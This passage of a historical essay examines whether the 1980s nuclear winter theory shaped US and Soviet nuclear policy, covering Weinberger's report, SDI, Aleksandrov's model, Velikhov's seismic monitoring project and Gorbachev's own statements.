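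Congress held hearings in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks's article, more than a year before the public heard of nuclear winter. Sagan, other scientists and some of their critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985, according to Scouras and colleagues. The executive branch also began work before Sagan's publicity campaign. In 1983 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, agreed to pay for the National Academy of Sciences' assessment, and the Livermore laboratory finished its own study that August.

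The government would therefore have studied the smoke even without Sagan's article in *Parade*, but it would have been much less likely to do so then without Crutzen and Birks. Official studies in the 1970s had covered fallout, dust and ozone damage but missed the smoke. By Weinberger's account, an Academy panel met in April 1982 to discuss dust, and somebody raised the newly discovered problem of smoke. Crutzen and Birks's work fairly clearly made a difference, though only at the second level of response.

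The Defense Nuclear Agency took the problem seriously. In his February 1984 briefing slides, *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, Lunn saw "serious potential for severe consequences" as well as very large uncertainties, which he thought research could reduce but not remove. That year the agency put $70,000 into a study of nuclear winter's implications for policy and $200,000 into a study of Soviet views on it.

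Also in February 1984, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a government-wide research plan. The General Accounting Office (1986), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, found in *Nuclear Winter* that the scientists and officials who drafted the plan had offered several budgets for 1986. The smallest kept spending at the previous year's $3.5 million, and the largest added $10.5 million. The White House approved an extra $2 million, which the agencies had to take from their other work.

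That money did not cover much, since observing one large fire from the air could cost between $400,000 and $1 million. The plan for 1986 also left out research on crops and ecosystems, though many scientists thought damage to them would cause the worst long-term harm. Some of the drafters had wanted a full-time manager, but they got a coordinating committee that could advise the agencies without controlling their money.

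In 1984 Congress ordered Weinberger to evaluate what nuclear winter implied for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence, and to explain how he would act on the results. Congress was dissatisfied with his report and ordered another for March 1986. It also passed a provision expressing the "sense of the Congress" that the president should propose a joint study with the Soviet Union. Scouras and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but it was not binding.

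The administration wanted to settle the science of nuclear winter before assessing what it meant for policy. A White House science office official told the General Accounting Office (GAO) that policy assessments were still years away. After reading a draft of the GAO's review, the science office complained that even discussing the theory's possible implications gave it more validity than it deserved. The GAO disagreed and kept the discussion in.

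In the last big official study of the decade, a panel of agricultural scientists convened by a White House committee and the Department of Agriculture used its own computer models of corn and soybeans to check the international SCOPE assessment. The Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988) agreed that even a brief drop of 5 to 15°C could destroy or severely reduce crops across the northern mid-latitudes for at least one season.

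The panel thought that SCOPE's worst case might be a "gross underestimation" of the effect on people. Modern farms need fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and transport, and a war that destroyed these could bring food production close to zero even if the climate didn't change. This made nuclear war look worse but nuclear winter less important, because many survivors might starve anyway. The argument applies mainly to bombed countries, since a country far from the fighting might still have its tractors but lose its harvest to the cold.

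William Graham, who had succeeded Keyworth, forwarded the report with a letter that distanced the White House from it. He wrote that the panel had found SCOPE's methods sound but had not checked its data, some of which had since turned out to be faulty. He added that this did not mean "that the conclusions in Scope 28 were endorsed". But the panel's chairman had written that the panel was in "general agreement" with those conclusions.

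### Negotiations, targets and civil defence

A third-level response would have been a change in the American negotiating position. Weinberger wrote that the number of nuclear weapons was "unacceptably high" and listed the cuts that Reagan had proposed. One proposal would have abolished longer-range intermediate missiles, and another would have cut each side's warheads on long-range ballistic missiles by about a third, to 5,000. Reagan had made both proposals before anyone had published an estimate of how cold a nuclear winter would be. The General Accounting Office found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped bring the two sides back to negotiations in 1985.

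The proposed cuts also fell far short of what Sagan had asked for. Two forces of 5,000 warheads each would still have totaled at least five times the 500 to 2,000 he thought safe for the whole world. Weinberger conceded that any reductions likely in the near term would not make much difference to the consequences of a war in which both sides fired most of their weapons.

War plans did not change either. An official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the General Accounting Office that they had neither issued nor planned any new guidance because of nuclear winter. When planners assessed the effects of a strike, they counted only the damage from the immediate blast, which left out the fires.

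Weinberger's main answer on targeting was that American strategy "consciously does not target population". He argued that studies which assumed attacks on cities misrepresented US policy. This may have accurately described what planners intended, but burning cities would produce smoke whether or not they were the intended targets. The General Accounting Office pointed out that the Pentagon had not said how many of its military and industrial targets were in or near cities.

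Weinberger reported that over about twenty years the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by about 30 per cent and their total explosive power by roughly three quarters, largely because more accurate weapons could be smaller. He presented this as helpful for the climate, which it probably was. But he acknowledged that such policies began "before such effects were under investigation", so they were not a response to the warning.

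He mentioned some possible new measures, including weapons that explode underground. Bombs set off closer to the surface might also start fewer fires, though they would increase fallout. He thought officials knew too little to choose between these measures. This was reasonable for this kind of technical question, but he gave no date or test for deciding when they would know enough.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran civil defence, took the same position and did not change its plans, though it had advice to the contrary. A consulting firm told the Pentagon in 1985 that moving people from cities to the countryside, as existing plans proposed, would not necessarily help them survive in the long run. They might need food, fuel, water and shelter for months instead of days or weeks.

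Researchers at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory were less worried. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense* (1988) found that people equipped to survive an ordinary January could survive the cold, and that both superpowers always had at least a year's food in reserve. The main danger was to countries without such reserves. The researchers conceded that distributing the food after a war would be extremely difficult, and the agricultural panel's findings on transport and fuel suggest this was the greater problem.

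### Weinberger's case for deterrence and missile defence

Weinberger's report made a serious case for leaving American policy unchanged. He argued that nuclear winter would "only strengthen" the policy's basic aim, which was to prevent nuclear war. The worse a war would be, the more important it was to prevent one, and in his view deterrence had done so for over three decades. Large American cuts that the Soviet Union did not match might tempt it to attack. A smaller arsenal would then make war more likely, even though it would do less harm if war came.

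This argument is serious because a deep cut in arsenals that reduced the harm from a war by 90 per cent but made war ten times as likely would leave the expected harm unchanged. To show that such a cut was worthwhile, its supporters would have to show that it would raise the risk of war less than tenfold, and climate models could not be used to estimate that risk.

Weinberger also rejected some people's view that nuclear winter would be enough to deter an attack, since the attacker would freeze along with the victim. He argued that nobody could be sure that every possible Soviet attack would cause such a winter, or that Soviet leaders would expect it to. He was surely right that a government should not rely on its enemy believing a disputed computer model.

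But Weinberger's argument leads to the same policy for almost any finding. If the climatic effects were severe, the United States needed strong deterrence to prevent them, and if they were mild, it had no reason to change its policy. Weinberger noted that officials had assessed other global effects of nuclear war and had concluded each time that the basic policy was sound.

The Pentagon's own consultants also warned that nuclear winter could weaken deterrence, a problem Weinberger had not addressed. Palomar Corp.'s *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis* took a year to prepare and reached the Pentagon a few months after his report. The Los Angeles Times obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act and described the findings in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Deterrence depends on threats that the other side believes. If even a limited American strike could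 cause a nuclear winter that threatened the United States, Moscow might doubt that any president would order such a strike. The consultants thought small missiles with single warheads might therefore be more useful than the MX, a new American missile with ten.

The consultants also warned that an attacker who feared causing a nuclear winter might prefer to strike the enemy's leaders and command centres, which would take far fewer warheads than destroying its missiles. This would harm strategic stability. But if only a huge war could cause a nuclear winter, they thought the risk would hardly matter for planning, because the immediate destruction would already be so great. The Pentagon said the study did not reflect official policy.

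Weinberger also used nuclear winter to support the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to develop defences against ballistic missiles. According to Scouras and colleagues, Reagan did the same. The argument was that fewer exploding warheads would produce less smoke, and that defences could stop warheads from reaching their targets, while a treaty could only limit how many a country was able to fire. Weinberger thought that even a simple defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. If defences also made missiles less useful, governments might become willing to give up the missiles.

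His own figures illustrate the point. If a limit of 5,000 warheads was a cut of about a third, each side had roughly 7,500 on its long-range ballistic missiles. If both sides fired all of them, 15,000 would explode. The proposed treaty would reduce this to 10,000, but without the treaty, defences on both sides that stopped half the warheads would reduce it to 7,500.

The argument's main weakness is that the defences would have to stop 87 per cent of these warheads to limit explosions to 2,000, the top of Sagan's range, and would have to protect both countries. If only the United States had a defence, and it worked perfectly, 7,500 American warheads could still explode in the Soviet Union, and the smoke would spread around the hemisphere to the United States. SDI was also designed to stop ballistic missiles, so it would do little against bombers and cruise missiles.

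Critics expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overwhelm the missile defence, as the scientists who argued for the ABM Treaty had warned in the 1960s. Weinberger replied that the United States had left itself open to attack under that treaty and the Soviet Union had increased its weapons fourfold anyway. This is a fair point against anyone who had promised that vulnerability alone would stop the arms race, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would have built fewer missiles had it faced a defence. The Palomar consultants added that smoke and dust might blind the defence's sensors.

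Weinberger applied his doubts about the science mostly to policies that the administration did not already have. He considered the effects too uncertain to justify changes in targeting or civil defence, but certain enough to cite in favour of SDI. He did make this case cautiously, saying that defences "may" provide an answer, and SDI was still only a research programme.

### Sagan's answer

Before Weinberger made the argument from deterrence, Sagan had answered it in *Foreign Affairs* by arguing that the climatic catastrophe should be made impossible. Deterrence only makes a war less likely in any given year, and it has to keep working for as long as the weapons exist.

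Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39 per cent. Even if better deterrence cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance over 50 years is still about 5 per cent. If arsenals were too small to cause a nuclear winter, a failure of deterrence would be a disaster for the countries at war, but it would not ruin harvests in other countries.

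This is a good reason to care about the size of the arsenals as well as the likelihood of war, and Weinberger's report contains no real answer to it. But Sagan could not offer quite the certainty he wanted. Most of the scientists the General Accounting Office consulted doubted that there was a simple threshold. Others thought that deep cuts would be hard to verify, might make war seem safer, or might tempt smaller countries to catch up with the superpowers. A country could also rebuild its arsenal in a crisis. Sagan's proposal would have had the large benefit of making the catastrophe much less likely once a war had started, but it would not have made it impossible.

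### The historians' disagreement

In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the most comprehensive history of the subject, Lawrence Badash concluded that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy. In an earlier article, he argued that the Reagan administration had co-opted the theory to promote deterrence and even SDI. Weinberger's report supports both claims.

Paul Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that nuclear winter influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons, although historians have largely dismissed it as a political movement. He sees it as a way for American and Soviet scientists to challenge what their governments told the public. William Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the article in *H-Diplo Article Review*, agrees with Rubinson that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders listened.

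Badash and Rubinson disagree less than it seems, because a theory can influence a debate without changing policy, and the evidence fits both claims. Rubinson is right that nuclear winter gave critics of the arms race an argument that officials had to answer. Congress held hearings on it, demanded two reports and passed a resolution on a joint study with the Soviet Union. But it did not use its power over the budget to stop a weapon or change a war plan, which supports Badash.

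In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway explain the hostility to the theory as part of a "right-wing turn against science". In Knoblauch's summary, hardline anticommunists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose the arms control work of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to which Sagan belonged. On this view, the attack on nuclear winter was part of a longer campaign that began with the tobacco industry's defence of smoking and later turned to climate change.

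Reason opened its 1985 article by comparing nuclear winter to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, as another case of incomplete science used for political ends. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), Edward Teller, who was promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, looked for ways to refute or weaken the findings of the TTAPS study, and Livermore staff helped him with a critical article in *Nature*.

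Inside the government, however, officials mostly resisted the policy conclusions, which they could do without denying the science. Teller himself wrote that nobody had excluded the possibility of a nuclear winter, and his former student Michael MacCracken went on studying it at Livermore. The Pentagon paid for much of the research and repeated the National Academy's warning in its report to Congress. Many of the objections were also scientifically sound, and the TTAPS scientists accepted several of them. Organised resistance therefore does not explain the government's response very well, though Oreskes and Conway may well be right about the campaign outside government.

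### Did nuclear winter cause the later cuts?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to reduce their long-range forces, and both made further large cuts after the Cold War. Some nuclear winter scientists have claimed part of the credit. Scouras and colleagues find "no definitive evidence" that the theory significantly affected these decisions, and describe claims that it played a major role as particularly speculative.

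The timing gives a stronger reason to doubt that nuclear winter changed American policy. The 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles that Reagan had proposed abolishing in 1981, two years before TTAPS. The American proposal to cut long-range forces also predated the theory, and American weapons had been getting smaller and fewer since the 1960s.

The size of the cuts does not fit the theory either. A government that wanted to avoid a nuclear winter would have aimed for a level that scientists considered safe, or at least for fewer targets in cities. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, so together they could still have at least six times Sagan's limit.

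Nuclear winter could have made a difference without leaving such signs. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons and had evidently thought about the climate, and the prospect of nuclear winter may have strengthened his wish to get rid of them. People close to him followed the subject: the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide to its records, lists several folders on it in the files of the science adviser and the National Security Council staff. Unless a document turns up connecting nuclear winter to a decision, the best estimate is that American negotiators would have signed much the same treaties without it. If it helped bring about the cuts, it probably did so by influencing Moscow, whose position changed more.

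### Why interest faded

By the early 1990s American officials had largely stopped paying for research on nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues suggest four reasons: the Cold War ended, nobody agreed on what to do about nuclear winter, the science remained uncertain, and the subject had been political from the start.

The end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war seem very unlikely, which probably explains why research almost stopped by 1994. But it cannot explain the earlier decline. By Scouras and colleagues' count, publications peaked soon after TTAPS and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Their count covers only full studies of the climatic effects and a selection of policy papers, so it is a rough measure of official interest. They also point out that the end of the Cold War cannot explain why interest stayed low after India, Pakistan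 and North Korea had built up arsenals and relations with Russia and China had worsened.

In 1986 the General Accounting Office found no consensus on what policies should change or when, and the proposals it collected ranged from massive disarmament to new kinds of nuclear weapon. This disagreement helps to explain why officials did nothing. It explains less well why interest faded, because people argued just as fiercely about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) throughout the decade and Congress kept funding it. But SDI had a president and a large programme behind it, while no powerful official had taken up nuclear winter.

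Officials most often cited scientific uncertainty as their reason for waiting, and Weinberger's report relies on it heavily. But uncertainty alone cannot have caused the decline in interest, because interest was growing fastest in 1983 and 1984, when scientists knew least about nuclear winter. The milder results of 1986 fit the timing better, since people in policy circles took the phrase "nuclear autumn" to mean that the problem had gone away.

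Critics also called nuclear winter political from the beginning. Scouras and colleagues argue that Sagan's campaign against the arms race gave officials who disliked his proposals an easy reason to dismiss his science. But the campaign also helped him get hearings in Congress and an audience of millions. His reputation probably did the theory more harm later, when the publicity had died down and it needed support from people who did not share his politics. This is hard to test, because an official who ignored the theory for political reasons would usually have cited the uncertainty instead.

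Officials did not regain interest in nuclear winter when research on it revived in 2007. In 2024 Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on the newer studies, and no visible interest from the governments of India or Pakistan, even though most of those studies describe a war between the two countries. They interpreted the review that Congress ordered in its 2021 defence act as a sign that a few members were concerned.

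## Nuclear winter, Soviet scientists and Gorbachev

Soviet policy on nuclear weapons changed much more in the 1980s than American policy did. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. By the end of 1987 he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests for eighteen months, let American scientists put instruments near the main test site, and signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Research on nuclear winter had failed to persuade Washington, and there is little evidence that it persuaded Moscow, although the physicist who organised the Soviet research was one of Gorbachev's advisers. There is better evidence that the physicist and his American friends influenced Gorbachev in other ways, especially on verification.

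### The Moscow model

Vladimir Aleksandrov ran the climate laboratory at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov* (Revkin, 1986) describes how he spent seven months of 1978 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, where he learned to use a Cray supercomputer. A simulation that took six minutes on the Cray would have taken 48 hours on his usual machine in Moscow.

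In April 1983 Aleksandrov attended the closed meeting where the TTAPS scientists presented their results. By August he and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had simulated a nuclear war themselves and taken a printed report in English to a conference in Sicily. According to a secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), such work normally took years in the Soviet Union, where even computer paper was scarce. The agency's analysts thought that Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, had probably told Aleksandrov to take up the subject and found him the resources.

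Aleksandrov and Stenchikov adapted an American model from 1971. It divided the atmosphere into only two layers of boxes, each more than 1,300 kilometres from north to south. But unlike the single-column TTAPS model, it included winds and an ocean that could cool, and they used it to run the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter.

The Soviet scientists also seriously overestimated how much sunlight the smoke and dust would absorb. Smoke and dust absorb some sunlight, which keeps its energy from the ground, and scatter some, much of which still gets through. TTAPS had published a single figure for both effects, and the Soviet scientists treated all of it as absorption, although dust absorbs very little. Goure's *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, cites Michael MacCracken's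 estimate that this was equivalent to about a billion tonnes of smoke, instead of the 225 million in the TTAPS baseline. The Soviet scientists had also assumed a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the baseline. They found that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40°C, while other models that allowed for the oceans gave around 10°C.

Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the mistake in 1985 by reducing the optical depth of the smoke from 7 to 2.2. Optical depth is the exponent in the formula for how much sunlight gets through, so with the sun overhead, this change raises the share reaching the ground from about 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent. They published the new results in English, but Goure found that other Soviet writers kept using the 1983 figures.

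Soviet scientists took their model, war scenario and smoke estimates from the West, so their work did not independently confirm the American findings, although Soviet spokesmen said it did. In October 1983 Sagan asked Soviet scientists for measurements from large Soviet fires and from their atmospheric nuclear tests before 1963. These would have been a real contribution, but the Soviet scientists never supplied them.

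The historian Giulia Rispoli has a higher opinion of the model. In *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, published in il manifesto, she cites the climatologist Alan Robock as saying that simulations based on Aleksandrov's models can still reproduce real climate patterns. This is compatible with the American criticism, because a model can simulate the ordinary climate well and still produce wrong results if its users put in too much smoke.

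### Propaganda abroad and a trial at home

Aleksandrov was an ideal spokesman. He spoke good English, loved hamburgers and had an Oregon driving licence, which he liked to show at airports when officials asked for his passport. He testified to a congressional subcommittee and helped draft a report on nuclear winter for the Pope. In April 1984 he told readers of a Soviet press bulletin that nuclear war "of any dimensions" would either end the human race or reduce it to below a prehistoric level.

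According to the CIA, Soviet scientists privately admitted that the work contained errors and that much was uncertain. Kirill Kondrat'yev, a Soviet specialist in atmospheric particles, suggested that Aleksandrov and like-minded colleagues had gone far beyond what their limited research justified. The agency's analysts concluded that Moscow was using the subject mainly to win over foreign scientists, who might then persuade Western voters and politicians that the American arsenal was too large.

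The Soviet authorities were less eager to alarm their own citizens. When an international workshop on nuclear war met in Leningrad in May 1984, the Soviet news agency TASS covered it at length in English, but *Pravda* and *Izvestiya* did not mention it. Goure suggests that officials feared too much bad news might "morally disarm our people before the aggressor", as one Soviet source put it. He also found no discussion of nuclear winter in Soviet military and civil defence publications. Goure was working for the Pentagon, which had reason to want the Soviet campaign discredited, but anyone could check what Soviet newspapers and journals had printed.

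The campaign lost Aleksandrov, its best speaker, in the spring of 1985. On 1 March Caspar Weinberger had singled out Aleksandrov and Stenchikov in a report to Congress for relying on an obsolete model and repeating exaggerations. At the end of the month Aleksandrov flew to Spain to speak at a conference of local governments that had banned nuclear weapons from their territory. Soviet embassy officials met him at Madrid airport and took him to the embassy for about half an hour. When he came out, he asked his driver to find a bar and began drinking heavily, which was unlike him. He disappeared in Madrid on the night of 31 March.

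Journalists and colleagues have suggested that he defected, or that the KGB or the CIA killed him. Rispoli says there is no concrete evidence against either agency, and she doubts that he would have defected, because he was a star in Moscow. Revkin, still following the case thirty years later, thought him "almost assuredly dead", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016). Because nobody knows what happened, his disappearance is not evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about his research.

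Vladimir Brodsky belonged to the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, and took part in demonstrations to publicise nuclear winter. The authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him. He was still in prison when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a joint Soviet–American organisation, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Knoblauch counts the prize as a sign that such efforts had some effect, but it went to an organisation that the Soviet government tolerated.

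Paul Rubinson argues that the theory challenged the Soviet system because it became a symbol of free information. That is plausible, and it helps explain why the government prosecuted a man for repeating what its own scientists were telling the Pope. But the prosecution shows only that officials feared independent protest, which they could have feared even if they believed none of the theory's claims about the climate.

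### What the CIA could not find out

The CIA prepared its assessment in December 1984 with the intelligence branches of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The analysts drew on contacts with foreign scientists and diplomats, press reports, and interviews with a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. They thought they understood the research fairly well, but wrote that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were "not known".

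The analysts' one lead was that Velikhov said he had personally briefed Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister; Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister; and Nikolai Ogarkov, until recently the chief of the General Staff. The analysts believed that the leaders had heard about nuclear winter, and guessed that the leaders expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on earth.

The analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy "solely as a result" of the research. They considered the evidence unconvincing and noted that Soviet leaders could see no American response to it. They also said the theory conflicted with Soviet war plans, which relied on massive strikes, launched before the enemy's if possible. If the theory was right, such an attack could ruin the Soviet Union even if no American warhead landed there. Soviet officials would probably avoid this conclusion by demanding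 a standard of proof that nobody could meet. Weinberger's report, three months later, also put off most decisions until the science was firmer, so each government could treat the other's inaction as a reason to wait.

The analysts suggested that a large increase in food stockpiles would be an early sign that Soviet leaders had become concerned about nuclear winter. Civil defence planners assumed that fallout might force survivors to hold out for about 30 days, but after a nuclear winter survivors would need food for about a year. In mid-1986 Goure still found no public indication that the theory had affected civil defence or military strategy.

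The analysts were writing three months before Gorbachev took office, and their forecast covered only the effect of nuclear winter by itself. The change in Soviet nuclear policy soon afterwards therefore does not refute it.

### Velikhov and the seismic monitors

Velikhov was a fusion physicist who had succeeded Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov in their positions and taken up their interest in arms control. Both men had discussed missile defence with Americans in the 1960s. Fusion research was unusually open to contacts between East and West, perhaps because nobody expected it to produce practical results soon. Velikhov had often visited the fusion laboratory at Princeton, and he was wearing a Princeton tie when Frank von Hippel first met him in Moscow in November 1983. In *Citizen Scientist*, an interview about his work with Soviet scientists (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von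 Hippel recalls that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev but hoped Velikhov's group was influential.

Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration, which wanted to keep developing new weapons, refused to join. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so did not need more, and that it might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan.

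That October, Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen, at the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. He suggested inviting a credible third party to confirm that the tests had stopped. Von Hippel found three candidates and brought them to Moscow in May 1986. An association of members of parliament could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which quickly raised $1 million from foundations and recruited university seismologists.

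By July the seismologists were working in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the test site. Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had put the project to the Politburo, the highest decision-making body, where hardliners strongly opposed it. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop it, but Velikhov replied that the seismologists were already there.

Velikhov also brought an international group of scientists to Moscow that month and asked von Hippel to explain to Gorbachev how a test ban could be verified. Opponents of a ban had argued that a country could hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from Norway in which an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands had obscured the signal of a Soviet test with only a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The earthquake's signal was mostly at low frequencies, and the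 test appeared clearly once those were filtered out.

Khrushchev's resistance to inspectors had helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963. Gorbachev now let foreigners run seismometers on Soviet soil and asked for nothing in return. This was a response at the third level, a change of negotiating position, and the case for the scientists' direct influence is strong. They thought of the project, found the people and the money, and moved faster than the opposition in the Politburo. The story of that last conversation comes from Velikhov himself, and it shows him in a good light. But the seismometers were certainly there, and without him they probably would not have been there in 1986.

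The scientists probably had less influence on the moratorium itself. Gorbachev announced it two months before the Copenhagen meeting, and von Hippel thinks Khrushchev's 1958 halt to testing may have partly inspired it. The Soviet Union had also called for an end to tests, on and off, since the 1950s.

### Sakharov and the treaty of 1987

In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik and failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, because Reagan would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet policy was to refuse large cuts without such limits, so an agreement required either Reagan to accept them or Gorbachev to drop the condition.

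Velikhov organised another international forum for February 1987. Soviet leaders let Andrei Sakharov, who had been in internal exile for criticising the invasion of Afghanistan, return to Moscow in time to attend. On 11 February von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Sakharov at home. Stone thought Moscow should ignore the American missile defence programme and accept deep arms cuts. Sakharov said he was planning to argue the same, since extra missiles would cost far less than any defence against them. He made the case publicly three days later and predicted that the programme would collapse.

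The KGB had hidden microphones in the apartment. Its chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, sent Gorbachev a transcript of parts of the conversation with a covering letter. After scholars gained access to Gorbachev's files, Matthew Evangelista obtained a copy and passed it to von Hippel. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, had underlined passages, most of them plain facts about the balance of forces. Von Hippel thinks Gorbachev may have been educating himself and collecting arguments to use in the Politburo.

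Nothing comparable survives from the 1960s. The transcript shows that the argument for dropping the condition reached Gorbachev in the year he signed the treaty. It does not show that the argument changed his mind, because others were privately giving him the same advice and the underlined passages were mostly about something else.

On 8 December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, with no limits on missile defence. The treaty bound both governments and removed weapons they had already deployed, so it was a response at both the fourth and fifth levels. Evangelista credits Pugwash with helping to prepare it, but the central idea was Reagan's own proposal of 1981. If scientists made a difference, it was by making Gorbachev more willing to accept that proposal. Some of Reagan's officials were furious when he did, because they had counted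 on a refusal and wanted to keep the missiles in Europe.

Pugwash had a more visible part in the talks on conventional forces. In September 1987, at a Pugwash meeting in Gmunden, Austria, von Hippel and three Western Europeans drafted a letter to Gorbachev. They proposed that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact reduce their tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had. The Warsaw Pact would have to give up far more. In November Gorbachev replied that their proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem". In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces closely followed the letter's plan.

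Gorbachev's reply could also mean that he already held the same view. Several Soviet analysts, including Andrei Kokoshin of Velikhov's group, had been recommending something similar. Von Hippel assumed that an aide had written the reply. The letter may have encouraged Gorbachev, but he probably didn't get the idea from it.

### What Gorbachev said about nuclear winter

According to many accounts, the idea of nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev. In a Retro Report documentary, von Hippel says that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that it increased his concern about nuclear war. Revkin told The World that Gorbachev "embraced nuclear winter". Neither says when or where Gorbachev said so.

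The best source is an interview Gorbachev gave in New York in September 2000, which Salon published as *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). The interviewer asked whether nuclear dangers had grown since the 1980s and whether the environment now needed equally daring action. Gorbachev answered that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us".

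This is first-hand testimony and deserves some weight. But Gorbachev gave it about fifteen years after the events, when he headed an international environmental organisation, and the question invited him to connect the two subjects. He did not name a decision that the models had affected, or say when he had learned of them. In the same answer he described those who had acted as "people of honor and morality", a flattering description of a group that included him.

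His supposed tribute to Sagan is harder to trace. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports, without giving a source, that Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence on ending proliferation at a 1988 meeting with Reagan. Even if he did, the missile treaty was already signed by then, and praising a famous American critic of the arms race in front of Reagan would have been good diplomacy.

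Gorbachev's reply to the letter from Gmunden is more useful as evidence because he was responding to a specific proposal at the time, though the reply is not about the climate. His acknowledgements of Pugwash are more general and cannot be linked to a decision in the same way.

Von Hippel's recollections are slight evidence against the theory. He spoke to Gorbachev three times between July 1986 and February 1987, and none of the exchanges he recalls was about nuclear winter. At the third meeting, Jerome Wiesner asked Gorbachev how many nuclear weapons it would take to deter him. Gorbachev answered "one", which suggests he did not need a climate model to convince him that nuclear war would be intolerable.

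Gorbachev's testimony therefore makes it likely that he knew about nuclear winter and took it seriously, but it cannot show that he would have acted differently if he had not known about it.

### Other reasons for the change

The Soviet economy was failing, and Knoblauch suggests that nuclear winter gave Gorbachev another reason to make military cuts he already needed. The economy explains the withdrawal of tanks well, since large conventional armies are very expensive. It explains the moratorium and the missile treaty less well, because a pause in testing saves little and the missiles were already built.

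The war in Afghanistan, which began in 1979, also strained the army and hindered better relations with the West. It gave Gorbachev a reason to seek agreements in general, but it does not explain why he admitted American seismologists. His two immediate predecessors faced the same war and weak economy, and neither took comparable steps.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 made the danger of radiation much more real. According to Goure, it also led Soviet propaganda to emphasise radiation instead of nuclear winter. Gorbachev later listed Chernobyl among the experiences that had shaped his view of the environment. It may have strengthened his determination and made it easier to argue for openness. But it came too late to explain the moratorium, or the plan he sent Reagan in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000.

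These early dates suggest that Gorbachev acted on his own convictions. He stopped the tests within five months of taking office, and within a year he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. Velikhov may already have influenced him, but no document shows it. Von Hippel adds that the peace movements in America and Western Europe encouraged Gorbachev, who saw them as allies against the military establishments of both sides. He would probably have pursued arms agreements even without Velikhov or the warnings of nuclear winter. The scientists had more influence on how he pursued them, especially on his acceptance of foreign monitors.

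### Why a few scientists could do more in Moscow

Velikhov reached one man, Gorbachev, while Sagan reached a huge television audience but changed no American weapons programme. In the United States, a scientist who wanted a new policy had to win over a president, his departments and Congress while rival experts attacked the argument in public. Even Reagan persuaded only a few of his own officials when he turned to disarmament. Gorbachev had opponents too, but Velikhov could present them with seismometers that were already in place. Soviet scientists still had the more direct access to the leadership that Evangelista describes in the Khrushchev years.

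Secrecy also made outside scientists valuable. Von Hippel used to bring Soviet diplomats copies of *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon publication with illustrations of Soviet bases drawn from satellite images. One diplomat exclaimed that their own defence ministry would not let them have such information. Civilian officials in Washington could get a second opinion on the military's figures from many sources, but those in Moscow had few besides Velikhov's group and its foreign friends.

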